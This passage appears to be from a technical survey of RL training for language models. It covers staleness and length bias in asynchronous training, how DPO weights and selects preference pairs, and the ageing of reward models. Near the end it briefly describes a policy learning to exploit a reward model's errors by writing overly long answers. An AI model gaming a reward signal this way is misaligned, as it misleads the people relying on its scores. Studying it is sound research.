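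The system in *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) meets that condition. At each step it requests 512 answers, eight for each of 64 prompts, and stops once the groups for 32 prompts are complete. It stores the rest and resumes them at the next step before starting anything new. The first step trains on the fastest half of the groups, but only 256 answers are left over after any step. The total shortfall therefore never exceeds one batch, which is at most 1% of the data after 100 steps.

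Resumed answers contain text from several versions of the policy. Tokens carried over from earlier steps made up about 40% of the total, and Zhou and colleagues saw no answer that needed more than five versions. In 12 comparisons on the AIME 2024 contest, accuracy averaged 2.1 points higher than with synchronous training. Two large gains account for most of that average, and the other ten differences ranged from −1.6 to +2.6 points.

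Their measurements also show that when an answer finishes depends mostly on its prompt. Answer lengths had a standard deviation of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens within a batch, but typically below 1,500 among answers to the same prompt under GRPO, so differences between prompts account for roughly seven-eighths of the variance in length. Prompts with long answers also tend to be harder. In Hu and colleagues' training logs, answers to problems that the policy solved one to three times in 16 were 39% longer than answers to problems it solved 15 or 16 times. Early batches therefore contain too many easy prompts as well as too many short answers.

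### DeepSeek's remedies for early batches

DeepSeek's program can discard short answers that come back early. In the example, discarding the 400 short answers from the first five intervals would give every batch the intended mix, but it would lose ten minutes' worth of data.

The program can also limit how many answers from each dataset are in progress at once. This controls length indirectly, because some datasets call for longer answers than others. The limits have to allow for that difference, because the rate at which a dataset supplies answers equals the number in progress divided by the time each one takes. Suppose chat answers take 10 seconds, mathematics answers take 300, and each dataset has 100 slots. Chat then supplies ten answers a second and mathematics one every three seconds, so mathematics makes up only 3% of the training data. An equal mix would require 30 times as many slots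 for mathematics as for chat. If a reward model scores the chat answers and a checker scores the mathematics, badly set limits would also change which of the two has more influence on the policy.

Training also depends on when the program starts new prompts. DeepSeek first tried launching a whole batch after each training iteration, but the training metrics oscillated severely, possibly because each batch repeated the start-up sequence, with short answers finishing first and long ones later. Waiting for a complete group of answers before starting the next prompt meant that one slow answer could stall the process. In the final version, the program starts a new prompt whenever enough answers have finished, whichever groups they belong to. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* does not report how much any of these measures changed answer length.

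### When the bias lasts

The counting argument fails if slow answers never reach training. Long answers spend more time in progress, so any rule that stops unfinished work is most likely to stop them. In the steady state of the example, about 13 short answers and 100 long ones are in progress at any moment, although the program starts four short answers for every long one. If the program aborted all unfinished answers at every update, the policy would never train on a 30,000-token answer again.

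Some systems do something close to this by requesting more answers than they need, keeping those that finish first and aborting the rest. If *APRIL*'s program discarded unfinished answers instead of resuming them, it would train on the fastest half of the prompts at every step. Hu and colleagues object to such methods because the discarded answers include the long chains of reasoning they consider most valuable, and because their absence distorts GRPO's advantages.

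Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about synchronous training. Dynamic sampling replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward, and it generates more groups than it uses. Keeping the first usable groups to finish would favour prompts with quick answers, so the unbiased procedure waits for all the groups and then chooses at random among the usable ones. *ARC* saves time by stopping a group early when its first few answers suggest that all the rewards will be the same. It can resume the group later, so a wrong guess doesn't have to remove a slow prompt from the data. In tests, it cut generation time by 37% and directly recovered 98.9% of the groups that the full procedure would have kept.

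Losing long answers from the training data doesn't necessarily teach a policy to be brief. Suppose half of the policy's answers are short, of which 50% are correct, and the other half are long, of which 80% are correct. The table gives the average advantages when correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, without scaling by the standard deviation or dividing by length.

| What the program does with long answers | Short answers | Long answers | Push on length |
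|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on them | −0.15 | +0.15 | Longer |
| Drops them before calculating the baseline | 0 | 0 | None |
| Cuts them off and marks them wrong | +0.25 | −0.25 | Shorter |

In the second row, the program compares the short answers only with one another, so their advantages average zero, and the absent long answers contribute nothing. The policy doesn't learn to write less, but it also doesn't learn that writing more would help. If long answers were usually wrong, dropping them would also remove the pressure to shorten. If the program trains only on correct answers, the policy does become briefer, because short correct answers gain probability and the absent long ones don't.

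Truncation is the strongest of these length filters because it turns a limit on computing time into a penalty in the reward, as the third row shows. Developers sometimes add such a penalty explicitly. In their single-turn experiments with smaller models, for example, Li and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and penalised answers that ran into the last 4,096.

### How an age limit becomes a length limit

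Developers often limit staleness because old data can destabilise training. In an asynchronous system, an answer ages while the policy is still writing it. In the earlier example, an answer's age, counted from the policy version that began it, grows by one update every 6,000 tokens. A limit of four updates therefore removes the 30,000-token answers but keeps the 1,000-token ones. Answers below 24,000 tokens always pass, and those between 24,000 and 30,000 pass or fail depending on when they started relative to the policy updates.

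Finished answers can also age while they wait for training. Li and colleagues separate the two kinds of ageing. Let $v_t$ be the policy version that wrote token $t$ of a $T$-token answer, $c$ the version in training when the answer was finished, and $j$ the version that trains on it. The average age of the tokens is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)+(j-c).$$

The first term on the right depends on how long the answer took to write. The second is the waiting time, which is the same for every token. If every answer waits for three updates, an age limit of four leaves room for only one more update during generation, so the longest answer that is sure to pass falls from 24,000 tokens to 6,000. Keeping the queue short therefore allows longer answers under the same limit.

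The effect also depends on how the program defines age. If it pauses an answer at each update and resumes it with the new policy, later tokens come from newer policies than earlier ones. The 30,000-token answer then has an average token age of about 2.5 updates when it finishes, and a limit of four on that average would remove only answers longer than about 48,000 tokens.

DeepSeek's program limits the share of old data and removes very stale tokens from the loss. It still trains on the rest of a long answer, but the removed tokens come from the opening. With a staleness limit of four updates, a 60,000-token answer would contribute only its last 24,000 to 30,000 tokens, so the policy would learn how to begin answers mainly from shorter ones.

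A program can instead enforce an age limit by waiting. *DORA* runs several policy versions at once and finishes each answer with the version that started it. The range of permitted versions moves forward only after every answer from the oldest version has reached training. This limits staleness without removing long answers, although a very slow answer can hold up the system. Age-based priorities in a replay buffer, by contrast, lower an old answer's chance of being reused after it has been trained on once.

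### Evidence that older answers are longer and harder

Hu and colleagues examined logs of 365,120 answers. The median length was 1,015 tokens for answers with no staleness and 1,495 for those one update old. The fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and the older ones 55.6%. They attribute the difference to selection, because hard problems take longer to answer and so the model is updated more times before the answer is finished.

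Their check on this explanation is weak. They sorted groups of answers into bands by pass rate, compared fresh and stale groups within each band, and found differences of less than 0.7 points. But sorting by pass rate guarantees that groups in the same band have similar pass rates, whatever the effect of staleness. A second comparison, of individual answers, probably has the same flaw. In its lowest band, fresh and stale answers both succeeded exactly 6.25% of the time, which is one success in a group of 16. Difficulty ratings from a separate, fixed model would give a fairer test.

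Li and colleagues held the policy fixed while recording how old each group of answers became, so changes in the policy could not explain differences in accuracy. Groups with lower accuracy still tended to be older. In a separate run, they rejected the oldest answers whenever the queue grew too long. Late in training, this run earned more reward on its training problems than synchronous training did, yet its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was about two points lower. That pattern would make sense if rejecting the oldest answers had left easier problems in the training data.

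Their method, PACE, is designed to avoid this bias. When an update interrupts an answer, the program compares the new policy's probabilities for the existing text with the old policy's. If they are nearly the same, the program gives little weight to generation time when choosing what to reject. It always counts waiting time in full. The table gives average accuracy at each run's best checkpoint within 300 steps.

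| Training method | Mathematics, 8B model | Mathematics with code execution, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Rejects by total age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Rejecting data by total age beat having no filter in both settings, so the benefit of fresher data outweighed any loss of hard examples. Discounting harmless ageing added about two more points. The comparison doesn't show whether the filters changed the length of the models' answers.

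### Experiments with controlled delays

Researchers can study age without these selection effects by delaying all the data equally, whatever its length. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on answers from a version of the policy that was a fixed number of updates old. Training was stable with no delay, but it collapsed at around step 220 with a delay of 8 updates, around step 150 with 16, and around step 130 with 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

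Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions, whereas in synchronous training they were nearly perpendicular. The researchers argue that stale data keeps pushing the policy in a direction it has already moved, so the policy overshoots. GAC shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the overlap is very large. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

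| Model | GRPO, no delay | GRPO, delay of 16 | GAC, delay of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

GAC recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, which supports the explanation. But GAC also shrinks some updates and skips others, so part of the benefit may come from changing the policy less.

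In their Stale-k experiments, Li and colleagues instead varied the maximum age at which an answer could enter training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned more slowly at first when the limit was higher, and slowest with a limit of 8 updates. Because this is a limit rather than a fixed delay, changing it may also have changed which answers entered training. The trend was milder in *DORA*, where learning was somewhat slower with an allowed staleness of 3 than with 1, but reward stayed close to that of synchronous training over 100 steps.

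Much longer delays need not do harm. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, collected enough answers for $N$ updates, used each answer once, and only then generated more. With $N=128$, the answers were between 0 and 127 updates old. Their method, GGPO, starts from the same best policy under a drift penalty as DPO. For that policy, the adjusted reward

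$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is the same for every answer to a prompt. GGPO trains the policy to even out this quantity within each group. The condition doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers, so the method needs no importance ratios between the old and new policies.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, GGPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% for every delay from 8 to 128. GRPO scored 42.6% at a delay of 8, changed little up to 64, and fell to 39.0% at 128. GGPO's stability depended on replacing the reference model with the current policy every 160 updates. With a fixed reference and a delay of 8, its accuracy was only 33.0%. When Zhang and Zhang trained with GGPO on one fixed collection of answers, without generating new ones, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked after 240 updates and then declined.

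GRPO tolerated a delay of 64 updates in Zhang and Zhang's runs but collapsed with a delay of 8 in Xu and colleagues' runs. The delays aren't directly comparable. In a cycle of 64 updates, the data starts fresh and has an average age of 31.5 updates, whereas Xu and colleagues kept every batch equally old. The models also differed, and Zhang and Zhang penalised drift from a reference model. A delay counted in updates is therefore a poor guide to how much staleness a training run can tolerate.

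All these experiments used mathematics with automatic checking and mainly measured accuracy, which would not reveal a change in the policy's tone or values.

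## How do selecting and weighting preference pairs alter the learned preference?

A preference label records what one judge chose, and usually no automatic check can show whether the choice was right. Selecting or weighting preference pairs therefore changes whose choices count, and it can also change which features of an answer are associated with being chosen. Researchers have studied length far more than any other such feature, mostly using human or AI judgements of chat answers rather than of mathematics.

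### The weights inside DPO

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how unequally it weights pairs. Let $m=s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the margin by which the policy's implied score favours the preferred answer. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's built-in weight. It falls from 0.88 at a margin of $m = -2$, where the policy ranks the pair wrongly, to 0.5 at zero and 0.12 at +2.

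This weight depends on the label and makes DPO reproduce the vote share. For the prompt on which 60% of labels favour the concise answer, let $u$ be the margin in that answer's favour. The majority's labels push $u$ up with strength $0.6\,\sigma(-u)$, and the others push it down with strength $0.4\,\sigma(u)$. At $u=0$ the pushes are 0.30 and 0.20, so the margin grows. At $u=0.41$ both are 0.24, so the margin stops growing. With constant weights, the pushes would stay in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 and the margin would grow without limit.

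The same mechanism gives mislabelled pairs a lot of influence. Once the policy ranks a certain kind of pair correctly by a margin of 2, a mislabelled pair of that kind has a margin of −2 and gets seven times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose changing the reference model to get more useful weights. They first train a model in the ordinary way, then restart from the original model and use the trained one as the reference. Suppose the first run reached a margin of +2 on one pair and −1 on another. Those pairs start the second run with weights of $\sigma(2)=0.88$ and $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned easily and less to pairs that conflicted with the rest,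 whether because the label was wrong or because the annotator had unusual tastes.

On models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this raised scores on two chat benchmarks by an average of about 2.5 points. But the new reference also changes the policy that training produces, because DPO fits the policy's preferences relative to the reference. If both runs reached their best fit, the second policy would end up twice as far from the original model as the first, as if a single run had used half the drift penalty $\beta$. Pan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for ordinary DPO too, so the extra distance probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

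### Which weights leave the preference unchanged

Any weights that a developer adds multiply the built-in ones. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the effect on a single pair. If a share $q$ of the labels favours answer A, and labels for A and B have weights $g^+$ and $g^-$, the best margin for A is

$$u^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

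The second term is zero when both labels have the same weight, so only weights that depend on the label change the learned preference, as in the earlier example of experts and beginners.

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) gives a preference pair less weight when the reasoning in its answers is uncertain. It breaks each answer into claims, maps how the claims support one another, and measures how uncertain this map is. It then averages the uncertainty of the two answers, so the weight is the same whichever answer was preferred.

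For weights that depend on the label, Abas and colleagues bound the bias at roughly $(1-w_{\min})\,\epsilon$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight and $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong labels. This bound covers only the harm from wrong labels. Suppose no label is wrong, so $\epsilon$ is zero, and 70% of labels favour A. Halving the weight of the labels for B would still raise A's predicted chance of winning from 70% to $0.70/(0.70+0.15)\approx82\%$.

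### Selecting pairs by their estimated influence

Selection gives discarded pairs a weight of zero. One common approach keeps the training examples that seem most likely to improve performance on a small target set. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK estimate each example's effect by comparing its gradient with the gradient on the target set. Swapping a pair's label reverses the direction of its gradient, so these scores depend on the label, and selecting pairs by them can change the learned preference.

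Driss, Frick and colleagues tested all three in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They selected from 155,577 human preferences collected by Arena, a platform where users compare chatbot answers. The target set contained science, mathematics and coding comparisons, labelled by qualified people or by correctness checks. They then measured how often the preferred answer in the selected pairs had fewer characters than the rejected one.

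| Selection method | Prefers shorter, top 10% kept | Prefers shorter, top 90% kept | Test loss, top 10% kept | Test loss, top 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% | 1.023 | 0.619 |

In the full pool the figure was 40.3%, and a random 10% of the pairs gave 39.9%. Counting words instead of characters gave almost the same results. TracIn therefore turned a pool in which the longer answer usually won into one in which the shorter answer won four times out of five. (The paper's main text describes the selected preferences as skewed toward longer responses, but the audit's figures show the opposite.)

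TRAK gives less weight to gradient directions that many training examples share. If one of those directions corresponds to length, that could explain why TRAK's selection was the least skewed, though the paper doesn't test this.

With only the top 10% of pairs, all three reward models did much worse than giving every answer a 50% chance of winning, which would produce a test loss of 0.693. Driss and colleagues suggest that the models may have used length as a shortcut, but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that had learned only that shorter answers win 57% of the time would have a loss of at most about 0.85 on any test set, yet the loss with influence functions was 1.764. Overfitting may have contributed, because the program trained about ten times on each selected pair to keep the number of training steps equal.

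Driss and colleagues caution that the audit describes only the selected data. It doesn't measure how much the trained models relied on length, and it doesn't establish that annotators chose answers for their length or that the skew caused the high losses.

Length can affect other selection rules too. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by the gap between the two answers' implied DPO scores, which can depend on length because they are summed over tokens. As a check, the researchers also tried keeping the longest 10% of pairs. This beat random selection on a test of reward models but did clearly worse than the gap rule, so the gap rule does more than pick long answers.

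### Learning the weights from a target set

Driss and colleagues propose keeping every pair and learning its weight. All the weights start at 1. The program trains the reward model for a while, calculates how a small change in each pair's weight would have changed the loss on the target set, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

On unseen science, mathematics and coding pairs, this gave a loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than without weights. The best selection method, TRAK with 90% of the pairs, reached 0.619. The model typically gave the correct label a probability of 56% with weights and 54% with TRAK (geometric means).

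The method also helped with unreliable data. The researchers mixed in 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The weights of these comparisons fell during training, and performance recovered in almost all cases. The researchers also tested labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human labels on 68% of pairs. Adding 110,000 of these to 45,000 human labels brought no improvement until the pairs were weighted, when the mixture did better than either source alone.

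Learning a separate weight for every pair takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues also trained a simple rule that calculates the weight from numerical representations of the prompt and the two answers. The rule worked about as well as the separately learned weights, and a rule learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion.

Weights can be chosen to make the reward model rank chatbots in the right order, rather than to fit a set of labels. In one experiment, this raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.541 to 0.625, whereas training the reward model directly on the ranking lowered it to 0.325.

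Learned weights can depend on the label, so they can change the learned preference, as intended. A few thousand target comparisons determine which of the 155,577 judgements count, and this moves the reward model toward the tastes of whoever labelled the target set. With a target of 3,000 expert-level comparisons, the weights sometimes overfitted after a few updates. The length audit covered only the selection methods, so it doesn't show whether the learned weights also favour shorter or longer answers.

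### Best-versus-worst pairs

Developers often create preference pairs by having the policy generate several answers to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The more answers the policy generates, the more the paired answers differ in reward and in any feature correlated with it.

Suppose reward and length are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and length has standard deviation $\sigma_L$. Then

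$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length of best}-\text{length of worst}]=\rho\,\sigma_L\,d_n,$$

where $d_n$ is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses $\rho=0.3$ and $\sigma_L=200$ tokens. With two answers, this correlation makes the longer one win about 60% of the time, which is close to the rate in the Arena data.

| Answers per prompt | $d_n$ | Expected length gap (tokens) | Preferred answer is longer |
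|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 68 | 60% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 140 | 69% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 171 | 73% |
| 200 | 5.49 | 330 | 89% |

The reward model's preference for length is the same in every row. Generating more answers only makes length a better predictor of which answer won, so a policy trained on the pairs has a stronger incentive to use it.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection with 5 to 200 answers per prompt. They scored the answers with a reward model and trained four models with DPO. Performance did not improve steadily with more answers, and it declined for some models. The most extreme pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overfitting.

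The study then compared 21 ways of choosing the two answers in each preference pair. The best results usually came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the prompt's mean reward with one two standard deviations below it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this beat best-versus-worst pairs by about 3 percentage points. Pairs with close scores did much worse. The study measured quality rather than length, so it doesn't show whether length contributed to the decline.

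For practical use, Xiao and colleagues pair the best of all the answers with the worst of five chosen at random. In the normal model, with 200 answers, this reduces the expected length gap from 330 tokens to 235. Choosing the rejected answer at random would reduce the gap further. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that pairing the best answer with a random one works about as well as pairing it with the worst, because the quality of the preferred answer matters most. With eight answers per prompt, random pairing would cut the expected gap from 171 tokens to 98.

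### How preference training lengthens answers

Preference-trained models tend to write and favour longer answers, and later papers usually cite Singhal and colleagues (2023) and Park and colleagues (2024) for this. According to *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), Park and colleagues attribute the tendency to a correlation between length and preference in the training data, which the model learns.

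DPO can amplify this correlation because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.01. With $\beta=0.1$, this adds 0.2 to the margin if the answer has 200 tokens and 1.0 if it has 1,000. Long rejected answers have an equally large effect in the other direction, so the sum doesn't favour length by itself. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that when preferred answers are systematically longer, the gradient pushes the model towards verbosity.

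In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO on MultiPref, a dataset labeled by human annotators, made a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's and an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 68 tokens longer. Some of the added length may be an improvement, since longer answers are sometimes better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a simple rule that favored answers from larger models.

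Repeating the process can compound the effect. A self-rewarding model judges its own answers and trains on those judgements. If it scores longer answers higher, its next version will write longer answers, and best-versus-worst selection will again favour the longest.

Longer answers also make progress harder to measure, because the AI models that judge benchmarks tend to favour length too. In AlpacaEval 2, a popular chat benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-turbo. To account for length bias, the benchmark reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how often the model would win if length did not affect the judge's choice.

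Raw and length-controlled win rates can differ considerably. In *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), preference training with the most effective version of the method raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's raw win rate from 5.8% to 49.6% and its length-controlled rate from 9.5% to 43.1%. By this estimate, length accounted for about 10 of the 44 points gained in raw win rate.

Correcting for length also changes which methods look best. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, and the researchers think the length control was responsible. Without it, a comparison may mostly measure length. In the *BA-DPO* experiments with the larger model, the judge ranked the training methods in the same order as their answer lengths.

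### Weighting pairs toward the current policy

Many preference datasets contain answers written by other models, and DPO counts a pair equally whether or not the policy would ever write anything like it. Zhou and colleagues' method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. Each answer gets the weight

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right),$$

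where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights, and the program treats it as a constant when taking the gradient.

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the policy gives ten tokens a probability of 0.1 each, the denominator is also 0.1 and each token's ratio is 1. Without the denominator, prompts with many reasonable answers would lose weight. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.68, so the likely token gets a ratio of 1.18 and the unlikely one 0.29. Averaging over the answer's length keeps long answers from getting almost no weight.

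With data from other models, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for the Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over five runs. Llama 3 gained less when the data included its own answers.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that weighting by the policy's probability is a valid correction only if the model that generated the data was equally likely to write any answer. Otherwise, a valid correction needs the importance weight $\pi/\mu$, which is the policy's probability of an answer divided by the generating model's probability of it.

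Suppose 90% of the stored answers are in style A and 10% in style B, the current policy uses the styles 60% and 40% of the time, and each style has equally many possible answers. Weighting by the policy's probabilities gives A a share of $0.9\times0.6/(0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4)\approx93\%$, which is further from 60% than the unweighted 90%. The ratio weights, $0.6/0.9$ for A and $0.4/0.1$ for B, restore the 60/40 mix. WPO's averaging and denominator keep its weights closer together than the raw probabilities, so it may distort the mix less, but it still doesn't recover the policy's distribution.

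WPO gives a pair the same weight whichever answer won, so the weighting doesn't change the best margin for any one pair. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions that use only one answer's weight, which makes the pair's weight depend on which answer won. Suppose A has a weight of 1, B has a weight of 0.5, and annotators are evenly divided. If only the rejected answer's weight counts, a label for A has weight 0.5 and a label for B has weight 1, so A's predicted chance of winning is 33%. Using only the preferred answer's weight raises that chance to 67%, and the rule then reinforces whatever the policy already tends to write.

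In the experiments, using only the rejected answer's weight worked about as well as the full method, while using only the preferred answer's weight did consistently worse, and in most settings worse than DPO. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it matters more for the rejected answer to resemble the policy's own writing than for the preferred answer to do so. The shift toward familiar answers may also have hurt the preferred-only version, although most pairs in such datasets have a single label, so this effect would have to carry over between similar pairs.

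Weighting pairs in this way doesn't remove DPO's other weaknesses. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model on human recordings and found that reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised its word error rate from about 5% to 30% with DPO and to 26% with WPO.

### Weighting pairs by reliability

Several methods from 2026 try to identify wrong labels and reduce their influence. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the label is right with probability $p$, the probability of observing it is

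$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p).$$

A label with weight $w=1$ counts as in ordinary DPO, one with $w=\tfrac12$ has no effect, and one with $w=0$ counts as if reversed. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and the policy. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model's learned preference strongly contradicts the label.

Luo and colleagues tested the method, RW-DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 19,852 comparisons, after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. The table shows how often a separate reward model rated the trained policy's answers above those of a policy trained with DPO on the unaltered labels. PLC-DPO is another method that corrects individual labels.

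| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Both correction methods performed well despite the reversed labels, even though they did not identify those labels accurately. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the reversed labels and 12% of the others. When 10% of all labels were reversed, only about a quarter of the labels it down-weighted were reversed ones. When 30% were reversed, the share was about half.

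Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. They may have corrected mistakes in the original data or suppressed honest minority judgements in a way that raised the reward model's scores. Agreement with the unaltered labels fell slightly for both.

When each pair has only one label, no method can reliably distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion on contested questions. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true preference margin $d$ is known, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the lowest possible error rate in telling reversed labels from unreversed ones is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 40% for a pair on which people divide 60 to 40, and 12% at a margin of 2.

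Suppose 90% of people truly prefer A, but 20% of labels are reversed at random, so 74% of the observed labels favour A. Under the formula from Qu and colleagues, giving the labels for A about 3.2 times as much weight as those for B restores the prediction to 90%. But if no labels were reversed and 26% of people really prefer B, the same weights raise the prediction to 90% when the true share is 74%.

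### When the model being trained sets the weights

RW-DPO uses the policy's own margins to estimate how reliable each label is, which creates a feedback loop. Luo and colleagues explain that giving less weight to labels that conflict with the model's preferences makes its margins larger. If the threshold for flagging a conflict is fixed, the method then flags even more labels in the next round. To counter this, they divide the margins by a measure of their spread before comparing them with the threshold.

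Such a loop can leave the minority label with almost no influence. Suppose each label's weight is the model's current probability for that label, and the model refits after every change of weights. On a pair with a true 60/40 split, the first fit gives 60%. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, so the next fit gives $0.36/(0.36+0.16)\approx69\%$. The next two fits give 77% and 84%, and the log-odds margin keeps growing by 0.41 each round. DPO's built-in weights instead favour labels that the model considers unlikely, so the fit stops at 60%. Adding a further weight equal to one minus the label's probability would overcorrect, and the fit would settle at 55%.

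RW-DPO has several safeguards against a runaway loop, but it still needs the first DPO fit to be roughly right. Its objective has the same value if every label is reversed and every weight $w$ becomes $1-w$, so only the starting point determines which labels are treated as correct. Luo and colleagues note that the first fit can fail when wrong labels are linked to a particular feature of the answers. Real disagreements often follow such patterns, for example when beginners prefer detail. The language-model test, however, reversed labels at random.

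*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies reliability weights to individual tokens because a rejected answer may still contain correct steps. In its theory, the ideal weights are subject to a penalty for moving the data too far from its original distribution, which limits how extreme they can become. The theory also assumes that a weight stays the same when the two answers swap places. The practical version, however, calculates weights from how much more probable the rejected token is than the preferred one under the current policy, and that difference changes sign when the answers swap. These weights therefore depend on both the label and the current policy, so a feedback loop can develop.

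Outside evidence can break the loop. Driss and colleagues get it from their target set, whose labels don't change as the reward model learns. Qu and colleagues try to manage without trusted labels. They calculate weights from the model's own scores and adjust the weighting rule so that the model makes the same choice after software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. This rewards consistency rather than correctness, so a model that always preferred the longer answer would pass the test.

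## What happens when preference data and reward models grow old?

Preference data can lose value after labelling because training changes the policy and, over months or years, the users may change too. This ageing happens between rounds of data collection, so it is slower than the lag within one asynchronous run. Ageing takes three forms, each with its own remedy.

| What has changed | What goes wrong | Remedy |
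|---|---|---|
| The policy no longer writes answers like those in the pairs | DPO adjusts the probabilities of answers the policy would rarely give | New pairs written by the current policy |
| The policy writes answers unlike any the reward model trained on | Scores become unreliable, and the policy learns to exploit the errors | New human comparisons of those answers, then retraining |
| People's preferences | Old labels misdescribe what people want now | New labels, even on old answers, or less weight on old labels |

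A common shortcut fixes only the first problem. The developer generates new answers with the current policy and uses the existing reward model to choose between them. The answers are fresh, but the reward model hasn't been trained on answers like these and still reflects the tastes of the people who labelled the original data.

### Pairs the policy would no longer write

Old pairs, or pairs written by other models, aren't always worse than fresh ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared pairs written by the policy with pairs written by a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For a Mistral base model, the stronger model's pairs gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate, perhaps because the answers were much better. For instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, the policy's own pairs worked better.

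The benefit of fresh data also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the answers, because earlier comparisons had often changed the algorithm as well. Fresh pairs helped mostly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Results about stale data in mathematics may therefore overstate the problem for chat.

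Fresh pairs also take more work, because a person or a model must judge them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch from the current policy before training and mixes it with existing data. Weighting schemes such as WPO need no new labels, because they give more weight to old pairs whose responses the current policy might still generate.

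### Answers the reward model has never seen

A reward model can be accurate on the answers people compared and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose its score is a linear function of answer length. People compare answers of 200 and 400 tokens and prefer the longer one 75% of the time, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then learns to write answers of 800 to 1,000 tokens, where people prefer the shorter one 75% of the time. The reward model still scores the longer one higher, and more comparisons of short answers would only reinforce this error.

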